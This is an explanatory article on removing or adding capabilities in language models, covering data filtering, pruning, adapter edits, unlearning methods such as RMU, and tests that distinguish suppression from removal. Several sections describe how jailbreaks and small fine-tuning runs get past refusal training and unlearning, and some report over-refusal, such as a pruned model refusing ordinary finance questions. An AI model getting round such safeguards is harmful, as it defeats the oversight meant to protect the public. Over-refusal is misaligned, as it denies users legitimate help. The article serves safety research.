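# Removing Unwanted Capabilities from AI Systems or Adding Wanted Ones

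## What does it mean to add or remove a capability?

A capability of an AI system is its ability to perform a type of task, such as translating French, finding errors in computer code or answering medical questions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have many capabilities because they learn from large and varied collections of text. Developers want some of these capabilities but not others. Researchers call a capability dual-use if it can be used for both good and harm. Knowledge that helps a laboratory manufacture a vaccine overlaps with knowledge that helps someone develop a biological weapon, and a model that can find a weakness in a computer network can help either the network's owner or an intruder.

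A developer can change what a model can do by removing a capability, preventing the model from acquiring it, or adding one that the model lacks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls the collection of capabilities that a system has its capability profile, and for this topic the capabilities missing from the profile matter as much as those in it.

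### How a model comes by its capabilities

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from other neurons and passes on the result. The weights are adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and they store everything the model has learned. Small research models have tens of millions of weights, and larger ones have several billion.

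Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and it repeats this over billions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as good answers to users' questions.

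Developers do not choose a model's capabilities one by one during pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that pretraining "bestows models with capabilities essentially indiscriminately", and that later training mostly makes those capabilities usable. Their example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from the occasional French sentences in them. A developer therefore cannot tell everything a model can do from the main subjects of its training data.

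A developer also cannot point to a capability directly in the data or the weights, so researchers use bodies of text to represent it. The forget set represents the capability the model should not have, and the retain set represents what it must keep. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the capability to remove and related fields, especially biology, as the capabilities to keep. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because their models, which had up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to give any signal on the dangerous ones.

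Even for a subject as familiar as medicine, Rathi and Radford had to decide what to include when they trained a classifier to find medical content. They included symptoms and treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but left out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery. Someone else would have chosen differently, and a model that counts as having had medicine removed under one definition would fail under another. Rathi and Radford also point out that some passages improve a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge, while some medical passages add little.

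Roland and colleagues formalise the same idea. They number the datasets from 1 to N, where dataset 1 is general "core" text and each of the others represents one specialised capability. A profile is any selection of datasets that includes the core. Their main experiment uses five datasets: the core, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp. For a user who should have virology but no other speciality, the retain set is virology and the forget set is the other three. Four specialities, each present or absent, allow sixteen profiles, so a developer who trained a separate model for each profile would need sixteen training runs.

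### Two starting positions

AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued for removing capabilities in forum posts in 2023, most fully in "Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs" (5 December). He proposed that a model for high-stakes use should have only the knowledge its intended application needs, though that application could be broad. His main reason was that testing only catches misbehaviour that testers think to look for or manage to provoke, whereas a model without abilities outside its job cannot fail by using them, even in ways nobody foresaw. Casper distinguished between blacklisting, where a developer names what the model should lose, and whitelisting, where the developer names what it should keep and lets everything else go. The argument about unforeseen failures favours whitelisting, since a blacklist only covers dangers that somebody has already thought of.

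One reply to an earlier post of his, "Eight Strategies for Tackling the Hard Part of the Alignment Problem" (8 July), argued that a developer who wants a system that definitely has some capabilities and definitely lacks others can use any mixture of adding and subtracting. Some wanted capabilities are quite specialised, such as interpreting human preferences precisely. The reply suggested that it might be quicker to add such a capability early, or speed up its development, than to wait for the model's general abilities to grow past that point and then remove everything unwanted.

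The reply is hard to fault logically, and Casper's proposal does not really conflict with it. In practice, the two positions rest on different empirical assumptions. The subtractive approach works only if the capability is really gone after the developer tries to remove it. For the additive approach to work, a system must be able to learn the specialised ability without most of the general ability the developer hoped to avoid. Interpreting preferences is not an obvious candidate for this, because it seems to draw on a wide understanding of people and language.

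Developers face the same choice when they prepare training data. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which argues that capability control deserves to be a goal of its own, contrasts filtering with curation. In filtering, the developer collects as much text as possible and then removes what might teach something unwanted. In curation, the developer lists the wanted capabilities and gathers text only for those. Filtering fails when the filter misses something and the model ends up with an ability it should lack. Curation tends to fail by leaving out wanted abilities, because no list can cover everything people will want a general-purpose model to do. Siddiqui and colleagues accordingly find curation mostly in the later stages of training, where a small amount of high-quality data is enough.

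### Suppression and removal

A model can fail to show a capability because of suppression or removal. Suppression leaves the capability in the weights but keeps it from appearing. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the capability, or never did. Siddiqui and colleagues call this distinction critical. Most of the safeguards that users of commercial systems encounter rely on suppression.

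Refusal training is the most familiar of them. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines such requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Siddiqui and colleagues judge that even when everything goes well, this only suppresses the behaviour that people marked down. Other safeguards add checks around the model without changing it. A classifier, usually a smaller model, reads each request or answer and blocks those it recognises as harmful. With vetted access, the provider offers a sensitive function only to users whose identity and purpose it has examined.

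All of these can work well against ordinary users. But jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid triggering the refusal training or the classifier, can get past them, and fine-tuning can undo a habit of refusal. How much that matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep its classifiers in place, restrict fine-tuning and close accounts. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers and fine-tune it however they like. The case for removing a capability is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

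Siddiqui and colleagues discuss this distinction as part of a larger argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. They observe that alignment depends heavily on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. They define capability control as setting limits that hold in every context. For example, a system should not give anyone detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever the stated reason. They want developers to pursue capability control separately, because a developer who treats it as a by-product of alignment will tend to work on it only in the last stages of training. They recommend acting at all three places they identify, the training data, the weights and the deployed system, because controls at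 each one fail in different ways.

They also conjecture that capability control, more than alignment proper, causes most of the performance loss that developers expect from safety training. They cite over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This is suggestive, but it is stronger evidence against refusal training than against capability control in general, because a model without the capability would have less need to guess at the user's motives.

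The weaker point in the argument is the absolute prohibition. It works well enough for the lethal pathogen but badly for most dual-use knowledge, where the same capability is dangerous for some people to have and valuable for others, and a limit on everyone blocks the valuable uses too. To address this problem, Roland and colleagues want access control as in computer security, where each user gets only the permissions the task requires, and they want it to rest on real differences in what the model can do. An untrusted user would then be talking to a system that lacks the capability, so a successful jailbreak would unlock very little.

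Researchers do not agree on a standard for removal. The strictest comes from work on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a trained model lose something. A second position paper, *Position* (2026), on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", holds to the original definition, under which the unlearned model should be approximately equivalent to a model retrained from the start on all the data except the forget set. If the forget set also contributed to a useful capability, the unlearned model has to lose that too. A method that deliberately preserves the capability may be very useful, but on this definition it is suppression or editing. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, likewise distinguishes methods intended to remove from those intended to suppress, and gives practical reasons for settling for suppression. Thorough removal often means changing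 all of a model's weights, which is difficult in large models and can damage their usefulness, and complete erasure is hard to guarantee. Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that even methods aimed at removal can leave traces from which the capability returns.

The retraining standard concerns data, however, and a developer worried about misuse cares about ability. A model can acquire much of an ability without the data that teaches it directly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models that never received a training signal on how to reply when the king is in check. In positions with two or more legal replies, the legal reply that a 64-million-weight model rated highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a model with the full training signal and 30% for chance. The model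 had learned a good part of the skill from the rest of its chess training, but it was still badly impaired, since it put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check.

When Marosi and Antal then restored the missing signal, the models reached a set level of competence with at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that an untrained model of the same size needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting the preliminary steps that restart the training procedure. So if removal means that relearning a capability takes as much training as learning it anew, the fair comparison is with a model of the same general competence that never had the capability. If the comparison were with an untrained model, hardly anything would count as removal. The amount of training this standard requires falls as models improve, since Marosi and Antal's models needed less of the withheld data the further they had progressed on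 everything else. Some gains came almost at once. One model had learned SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, without any training signal on closing rings of atoms. It gave the correct closing digit a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 two training steps after the signal returned.

A relearning test is a routine way to check this. The researcher fine-tunes the model on material from the forget set and measures how quickly the capability returns. Roland and colleagues use a fixed sample of 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, to represent an attacker with limited means. They expect that someone with much more data or computing power would recover part of the capability even from a model that never saw the material.

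### Two ways of measuring what is left

A difference in loss is hard to interpret because loss falls quickly at the beginning of training and slowly at the end. A gap of 0.1 may correspond to a few minutes of training or to several weeks. Two groups of researchers have addressed this by converting loss into computation, each in a different way.

Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data, forget set included, and record its loss on each subject about a hundred times along the way. To these points they fit a smooth curve, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), which gives the loss L after s training steps; A, s₀ and α are constants that they fit separately for each subject. Read backwards, the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss. The compute ratio of a tested model M on a dataset D is then

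CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on D).

Suppose a hypothetical baseline trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.00 on virology, and its curve has α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0. The developer tries to remove virology from another model, which finishes with a loss of 2.52. The baseline reached that loss at about step 10,000, so the compute ratio is 0.1. If the other model had finished at 2.10, only 5% above the baseline, the ratio would have been about 0.61, because the last small improvements take so much computation. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 on everything the model should keep and 0 on everything it should lack.

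A model's compute ratio doesn't get near 0 just because its training data lacked a subject, since general knowledge of the language lowers the loss on any text. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 26 million weights on children's stories and left out the stories about deadlines and time limits. The compute ratio on deadline stories was still 0.65. Most of the loss on a story about a deadline depends on being able to write English stories, which the models could do, so the ratio doesn't mean that 65% of some ability had survived.

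Rathi and Radford report an "effective compute slowdown" instead. They train unfiltered baseline models of different sizes, each with an amount of data suited to its size, and plot final loss against the compute used in training. They then interpolate between the baselines to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. For their largest model, with the strongest form of filtering, this was less than 1/7,000 of the compute the filtered model had used, which they call a slowdown of more than 7,000×. Filtering out whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30×. When model size and data grow in proportion, compute rises roughly with the square of model size, so a 7,000× slowdown means that the filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, does about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model with some 20 million.

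Taking the reciprocal of the slowdown does not give the compute ratio, so a slowdown of 7,000× does not mean a compute ratio of 0.00014. The compute ratio compares the tested model with a single baseline of fixed size at an earlier point in its training, while the slowdown compares the tested model with other, mostly smaller models that have finished training. A large model a tenth of the way through training and a small model that used the same compute for its full training differ in size and in how much text they have seen, so there is no reason to expect them to have equal losses on medicine or virology.

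The baselines were also trained on different amounts of the unwanted material. Rathi and Radford's classifier marked 18% of the documents in their corpus as medical, whereas the four specialities in Roland and colleagues' main experiment together made up 1% of the core text. A baseline trained on more of the unwanted material has a larger lead over a model trained on none of it, which makes any removal method look more powerful. Either measure ranks methods fairly within one study, but comparing a ratio of 0.3 from one study with a slowdown of 30× from another is little help in judging which model has less knowledge of the removed subject.

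## Can unwanted capabilities be cut out of a trained model by pruning?

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network. Engineers normally use it to make a network smaller and cheaper to run, so they delete the parts that contribute least to its performance. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots used it to damage specific capabilities, by looking for neurons that matter a great deal to one capability and little to everything else. If a capability had its own neurons, deleting them would fully remove it.

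### Selective pruning

The method, called selective pruning, needs only a forget set and a retain set. In the main experiment, the forget set was computer code, and the retain set was the Pile, a large, general text collection, without the documents labelled as coming from the code-sharing site GitHub.

A neuron's activation is the number it passes on to other neurons, and for most neurons this number is close to zero most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore take a neuron to be important for a body of text if its activation there is often far from zero. They run the model on a sample of about 100,000 tokens and average the size of each neuron's activation, ignoring the sign, to get its importance I. They do this for both sets and then give each neuron n a score:

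Score(n) = I(forget, n) ÷ (I(retain, n) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents a division by zero when a neuron is silent on the retain set. Here is the calculation for three invented neurons, with ε = 0.01:

| Neuron | Importance for code | Importance for general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.20 ÷ 1.20 = 1 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.02 ÷ 0.40 = 0.05 |

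Pruning removes neuron A first. Neuron B is more active on code than A is, but it stays because it is just as active on general text. A developer who wanted to keep the model's coding ability and remove its other abilities would swap the two sets, and pruning would then remove neuron C first.

Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting the weights into and out of them to zero. They then run both datasets through the pruned model, calculate new scores and delete another 2%. After fifty rounds no neurons are left, so a developer would stop once the damage to general ability reached some limit.

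They measure again after every round because earlier research had found that when one part of a language model is missing, another part may take over its function. A neuron that looked irrelevant in the intact model can therefore become important later. Repeating the measurement helped only slightly. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, deleting the same number of neurons in one step worked about as well until pruning became heavy, when coding accuracy rose again as more neurons were deleted.

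One of the larger models they tested was OPT-6.7B, which Meta released in 2022. They measured accuracy as the share of tokens for which the model's first guess was right. Pruning that cut coding accuracy by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. If the drop on general text was limited to 5%, coding accuracy could be cut by about 35%. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text, so the loss rose by 4.2 on code and 0.69 on general text. The pruning was clearly selective, but an increase of 0.69 is still large, given how slowly loss falls late in training.

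How well pruning works depends on which capabilities the developer wants to separate. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. In an image classifier with a hundred classes, pruning reduced accuracy on the class "rocket" from 93.9% to zero and lowered accuracy on the other classes by only 0.4 percentage points. Dangerous capabilities are probably hard to separate, as Python was, because the hazardous parts of virology or network security share most of their content with the harmless parts.

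It also matters where in the model the developer cuts. These models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned each type and measured the largest gap they could get between the loss of coding accuracy and the loss of general accuracy. In OPT-1.3B the gap was 59.6 points when they pruned feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. Deleting entire attention heads, the units an attention layer is divided into, was even less selective. *Forget-It-All* (2026), which prunes concepts out of image generators, also got its best results in the feed-forward layers. Pruning the attention layers either spoiled the pictures or left traces of the concept.

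Pythia-1.4B was the exception, with gaps of 46.2 and 46.6. Its developers trained it without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, while OPT's developers used dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make capabilities harder to separate, because it would encourage the network to keep spare copies, but they now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised. If so, how well a model can be pruned depends partly on how it was trained.

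Some deletions did far more damage than the scores predicted. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned Llama 2 7B to stop it producing toxic comments, one round removed 0.5% of the neurons in each type of layer and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.6 points. After a second round of the same size, that score could fall to zero. They attributed this to a few critical feed-forward neurons.

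They also hypothesise that pruning is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to hide it. They did not test this hypothesis, citing the cost of retraining large models for a relearning test.

### Capabilities spread over many neurons

A later experiment gives reason to doubt that pruning eradicates much. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to keep only a model's ability to predict Python code. They estimated how much removing each part of Llama-3.2-1B would change the loss on Python, then deleted the parts that mattered least. For comparison, they deleted the same number of parts at random from a second copy. They then gave both copies recovery training, which is further training on Python to repair the damage.

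The model they had pruned by score started out better, as expected if the scores were informative, but recovery training closed the gap. In one pair of runs, they deleted half of the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of the residual stream, the channel that carries information from layer to layer. When the model pruned by score had recovered to the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model does not divide into Python neurons and non-Python neurons, or at least that they could not find such a division with their scores.

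That qualification matters because the scores were partly poor. They correlated well with the true effect of deleting a neuron (0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all with the effect of deleting a residual-stream dimension (0.05), so choosing those dimensions by score was not much better than choosing them at random. Michaud and colleagues also did not measure what the pruned language models had lost outside Python, so the experiment does not directly test whether pruning removes a capability. But if a model can lose half its neurons at random and recover its Python ability after some training, a model that has lost its supposed coding neurons may well recover its coding ability in the same way. Similarly, in small networks that they trained on an artificial task, they could often partly restore the skill they had meant to prune away.

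The likely reason is that networks use distributed representations. A feature is something the network represents, such as "this text is a Python comment". It is usually a pattern of activation across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Michaud and colleagues cite the superposition hypothesis as one explanation. According to this hypothesis, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it cannot give each feature its own neuron, or even a direction at right angles to all the others. Instead, it uses overlapping directions, which interfere little with each other as long as only a few features are active at once.

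A network with two neurons and three features shows why this makes pruning fail. Suppose the features point in three directions 120 degrees apart. Written as the activations of the two neurons, the first is (1, 0), the second (−0.5, 0.87) and the third (−0.5, −0.87). A developer wants to remove the second feature. Deleting the first neuron destroys the first feature and leaves the second with 87% of its strength. Deleting the second neuron leaves the second and third features both at −0.5 on the remaining neuron, which makes them indistinguishable. No choice of neuron removes the second feature alone. A direction in the space of activations could single it out, but neuron pruning can only delete whole neurons.

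### Cutting more finely than the neuron

Two methods from 2026 respond to this problem by no longer targeting individual neurons. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) trains a small correction to the weight matrices in every layer instead of deleting anything. It uses LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The product has rank 2, meaning it can act on only two independent directions. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which has about 4.2 million weights, the correction has only 8,192 adjustable numbers. Each change is small, but together they reach across the whole model, which suits a capability that is spread out.

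Training pushes the model to assign equal probability to right and wrong answers. For example, given a request to translate "hello" into French, it lowers the log-probability of "bonjour" relative to "adios". Training also penalizes any effect the adapter has on ordinary text, which protects general ability, and two more penalties keep the correction small and sparse.

On Llama-3.2-1B, Fu and colleagues reduced accuracy on five target tasks by 20 to 43 percentage points, while perplexity on general text stayed within 0.1 of its original 11.1. Eight rival methods did worse, some of them far worse, but most were designed to locate important components. Fu and colleagues had to turn these into removal methods by adding noise to the components each one located, whereas their own method trained directly for the result they measured.

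Their wider test, on 24 tasks, had more uneven results. Average accuracy on the targeted task fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, but spatial reasoning improved slightly, and removing common-sense reasoning lowered the model's average score across all the tasks from 0.50 to 0.38. Arithmetic fell from 100% to zero, even though a model that knew no arithmetic should get about half the questions right by luck, because the test counts an answer as right when the model gives it a higher probability than the wrong alternative. Unless ties explain the zero, the edited model was favouring the wrong answers, and it would need some arithmetic to do that consistently. In one published example, where the model had to work out who received a gift, the edit made it favour the wrong name instead of the right one.

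Fu and colleagues found that rank 2 gave more consistent results than rank 4 or 8, and they infer from this that capabilities have a low-rank structure. This inference is less certain than the result, because a small change can disable a much larger mechanism, and they acknowledge that their correction may not be the only or the smallest one that works. They report no relearning test, which would be informative because somebody with the weights could train another adapter of the same size in the opposite direction.

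### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did run such a test. They prune single weights instead of neurons, and their target is a model's ability to produce harmful answers once a jailbreak has got past its refusals. To find the relevant weights, they disable a model's refusals, collect its answers to 412 harmful requests, and compute for each weight w

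I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss on those answers and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which it changes with w. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(w). If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2, its score is −0.1, and deleting it would raise the loss on harmful answers by about 0.1. The most negative scores therefore belong to the weights that do most to support harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues list these, strike off any that also matter for harmless instructions, and set the rest to zero.

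They needed to delete only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. They tested the models with two attacks at once, disabling refusal and writing the start of the answer for the model, and rated the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. On validation requests from the collection they had used to find the weights, pruning lowered the rating by 82–95% in three models of 8 to 32 billion weights, and it lowered scores on a trivia test by at most five points. Pruning worked less well on requests from a different collection. The 8-billion-weight Llama model's rating fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the largest model still scored 0.46 after pruning.

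Unlike in the Python experiment, the choice of weights mattered here. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect, although nobody retrained these models before the comparison. Deleting weights that Orgad and colleagues had found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so these different harms depend on some of the same weights.

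The weights that produce harmful content are largely separate from those the model uses to recognise harm. The sets of weights for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful content hardly overlapped, and pruned models could still explain why a request was dangerous once the researchers had got them past a refusal. The separation isn't perfect, since the pruned Llama model called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and refused 70% of ordinary questions about personal finance, also up from 2%.

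Safety training appears to create much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B after successive stages of training, with refusals disabled and at most ten points of trivia accuracy lost to pruning. Pruning reduced harmful output by 38.5% after the model had learned to imitate good answers, and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trained it to favour better answers over worse ones. Harmful output was also easier to separate from general ability in larger models, and in the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, the method could not separate them at all. This is mildly encouraging for larger systems, but Orgad and colleagues tested nothing near the size of the strongest models of 2026, and they present their results as insight into how models work, not as a defence ready for use.

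The more serious limit is that the method leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. It cleanly removed only the model's readiness to turn that knowledge into a harmful answer. In a test on factual knowledge, pruning the weights behind correct trivia answers damaged the model's other abilities in proportion to the knowledge removed.

The effect of pruning partly survived fine-tuning that was not meant to undo it. After training on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken refusals, the unpruned Llama model scored 0.30 for harmfulness and the pruned one scored 0.04. The difference was smaller for the largest model, which scored 0.22 unpruned and 0.15 pruned. For the relearning test, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, which largely restored their ability to produce harmful answers.

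The recovery was incomplete, and automatic ratings tended to overstate it. A retrained model would often copy the form of a harmful answer but leave out the substance. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, one retrained model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, while the unpruned model gave a full specification, yet the answers were rated 0.81 and 0.95 respectively. A second model, which judged how useful the answers would be to a malicious user, gave the pruned models lower marks overall. Still, the retraining used only thirty examples, far fewer than the 512 text sequences that Roland and colleagues allow an attacker of limited means. By that standard, the pruning changed the weights in a way that suppressed the capability without removing it, and anyone able to fine-tune the model could reverse most of the suppression with very little effort.

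## Does unlearning erase a capability or only hide it?

Unlearning uses a forget set and a retain set, as pruning does, but it continues the model's training instead of deleting parts, so the training procedure itself finds which weights to change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give a general form in which training minimises the sum of two losses:

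total loss = forget loss, averaged over the forget set + retain loss, averaged over the retain set.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted capability, while the retain loss rises if the model gets worse at anything else. A developer needs only the finished model and a modest amount of text, so unlearning usually costs far less than training a new model.

### Three forget losses

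Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights at each step to raise the loss on the forget set. This means minimising log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the forget-set text. Log p has no lower limit (it is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001), so the training never reaches an endpoint. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call such methods "notoriously unstable at scale" and say that they often damage unrelated abilities.

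Researchers have tried to tame it in several ways. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, with a weight α that sets how much it counts:

L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain).

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the collapse by pushing less hard to lower a text's probability once it is far below what the original model gave it. Lizzo and Heck also survey less closely related methods, including some that fine-tune the model on the forget set and then subtract the resulting weight change from the original weights.

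MaxEnt, short for maximising entropy, trains the model towards assigning the same probability to every possible next token of the forget-set text, which gives the training a definite end point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each would get a probability of 0.00002, and the loss on that text would settle at 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000. Zhu and colleagues dropped MaxEnt after preliminary tests because their models lost fluency. But Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found it better than RMU, the third method, at removing multiplication and division from small models while keeping addition and subtraction. The MaxEnt model got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems, against 62% and 6.8% for RMU.

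RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations inside the model instead of its outputs. The developer picks one layer and minimises

L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the list of activations at that layer for a token x, h₀(x) is the same list in the original model, and E is the average over the tokens of each set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines u as a random vector of length 1, chosen in advance, and c as a positive number that sets how far along u the target lies.

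In a layer of two neurons with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, 8). A token of virology text with activations (3, 1) contributes (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58 to the first term. Training reduces this term by moving the activations for every forget-set token towards (6, 8), so the later layers receive much the same signal whatever the question was. The second term keeps the activations for retain-set tokens where they were.

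### Scores near chance

To test unlearning methods on dangerous knowledge, researchers needed questions they could publish without helping anyone build a weapon. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The version that *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes has 3,668 questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Developers hope to lower a model's score to about that level without changing its scores on other tests.

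Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a real attack.

CUT, a forerunner of RMU, pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. It lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

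That average hid sharp drops close to the target, in MMLU's own sections on virology and computer security, which ask about introductory and mostly harmless material. Zhu and colleagues saw similar damage when they used RMU to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Its score on ordinary computer security ended at 25%, which is chance, and its score on school mathematics fell from 75.3% to 51.8%. The mathematics score fell to 1.8% with a cruder forget set, which other researchers had scraped from the web and filtered by length or keywords, so the choice of forget set can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

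Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge remained in the model despite the low scores. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that the method had done more than mask the knowledge. They also tried an automated jailbreak on two test prompts. It broke the original 34-billion-weight Yi model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps.

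### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

Neither check could establish whether the knowledge was erased or only hidden, because knowledge can remain in the weights without reaching the activations that a probe reads, and one failed jailbreak is little evidence that the next will fail. An ordinary relearning test is also inconclusive, because a model that does well again after training on forget-set material may have recovered the old knowledge or simply learned the material again.

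In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test whether unlearning erases facts or only hides them. They choose facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events. They apply unlearning to all of these facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and then ask about the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, the retraining cannot teach the held-back answers, so if the model can give them, they must have been in its weights all along. This happens when unlearning has suppressed the whole group of facts in some shared way, since retraining on part of the group then lifts the suppression from all of it.

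The test is based on a stricter standard than a low score. Deeb and Roger express this standard as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer, meaning that nobody could learn anything about the answer by studying the weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed that fact, the weights would be the same as if the right answer had been 1949.

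They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test. They then calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-back facts ÷ accuracy of the original model on them, both after the same retraining.

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Retraining brought back most of the years even after RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

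The exception was a set of random birthdays for invented people, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for these birthdays was below 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so these two methods had removed most of what fine-tuning had added, but RMU had not. Benchmarks that test unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning are therefore likely to make methods look more effective than they are. As a control, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays before retraining reached at most 31.2% on the held-back ones, which confirms that retraining leaks very little.

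High recovery in this test is strong evidence that unlearning only hid the facts. Low recovery is weaker evidence of removal because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass. The test also covers only facts. An ability such as writing code is hard to divide into parts that give no information about one another, so researchers still depend on ordinary relearning tests for such abilities.

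Relearning tests also need careful interpretation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran them on unlearned versions of four models. Versions that had hardly changed recovered almost nothing, because they had lost almost nothing. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had badly damaged recovered at most 1.2 percentage points, because they were too damaged to benefit from so little training. A low recovery figure is encouraging only if the model had clearly lost the target knowledge and still worked well otherwise. The overall verdict on older methods has changed little since 2024. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites work that found them about as easy to reverse as ordinary safety fine-tuning.

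### Making the change harder to undo

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that suppression may be so common because training stops changing the relevant parts of the network once unlearning has made them inactive and they no longer affect the output. Its method, MUDMAN, therefore trains a copy of the model to be good at the unwanted capability, works out on that copy which changes would harm the capability, and applies those changes to the main model.

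MUDMAN also restricts which weights may change. Each weight has one gradient for unlearning and one for the retain set, and at each step MUDMAN applies the unlearning update only to weights that both gradients would move in the same direction. This rule tries to avoid damaging the model, whereas other methods let unlearning do damage and then try to repair it with retain-set training. A third component rescales the unlearning gradients, which otherwise shrink as training goes on.

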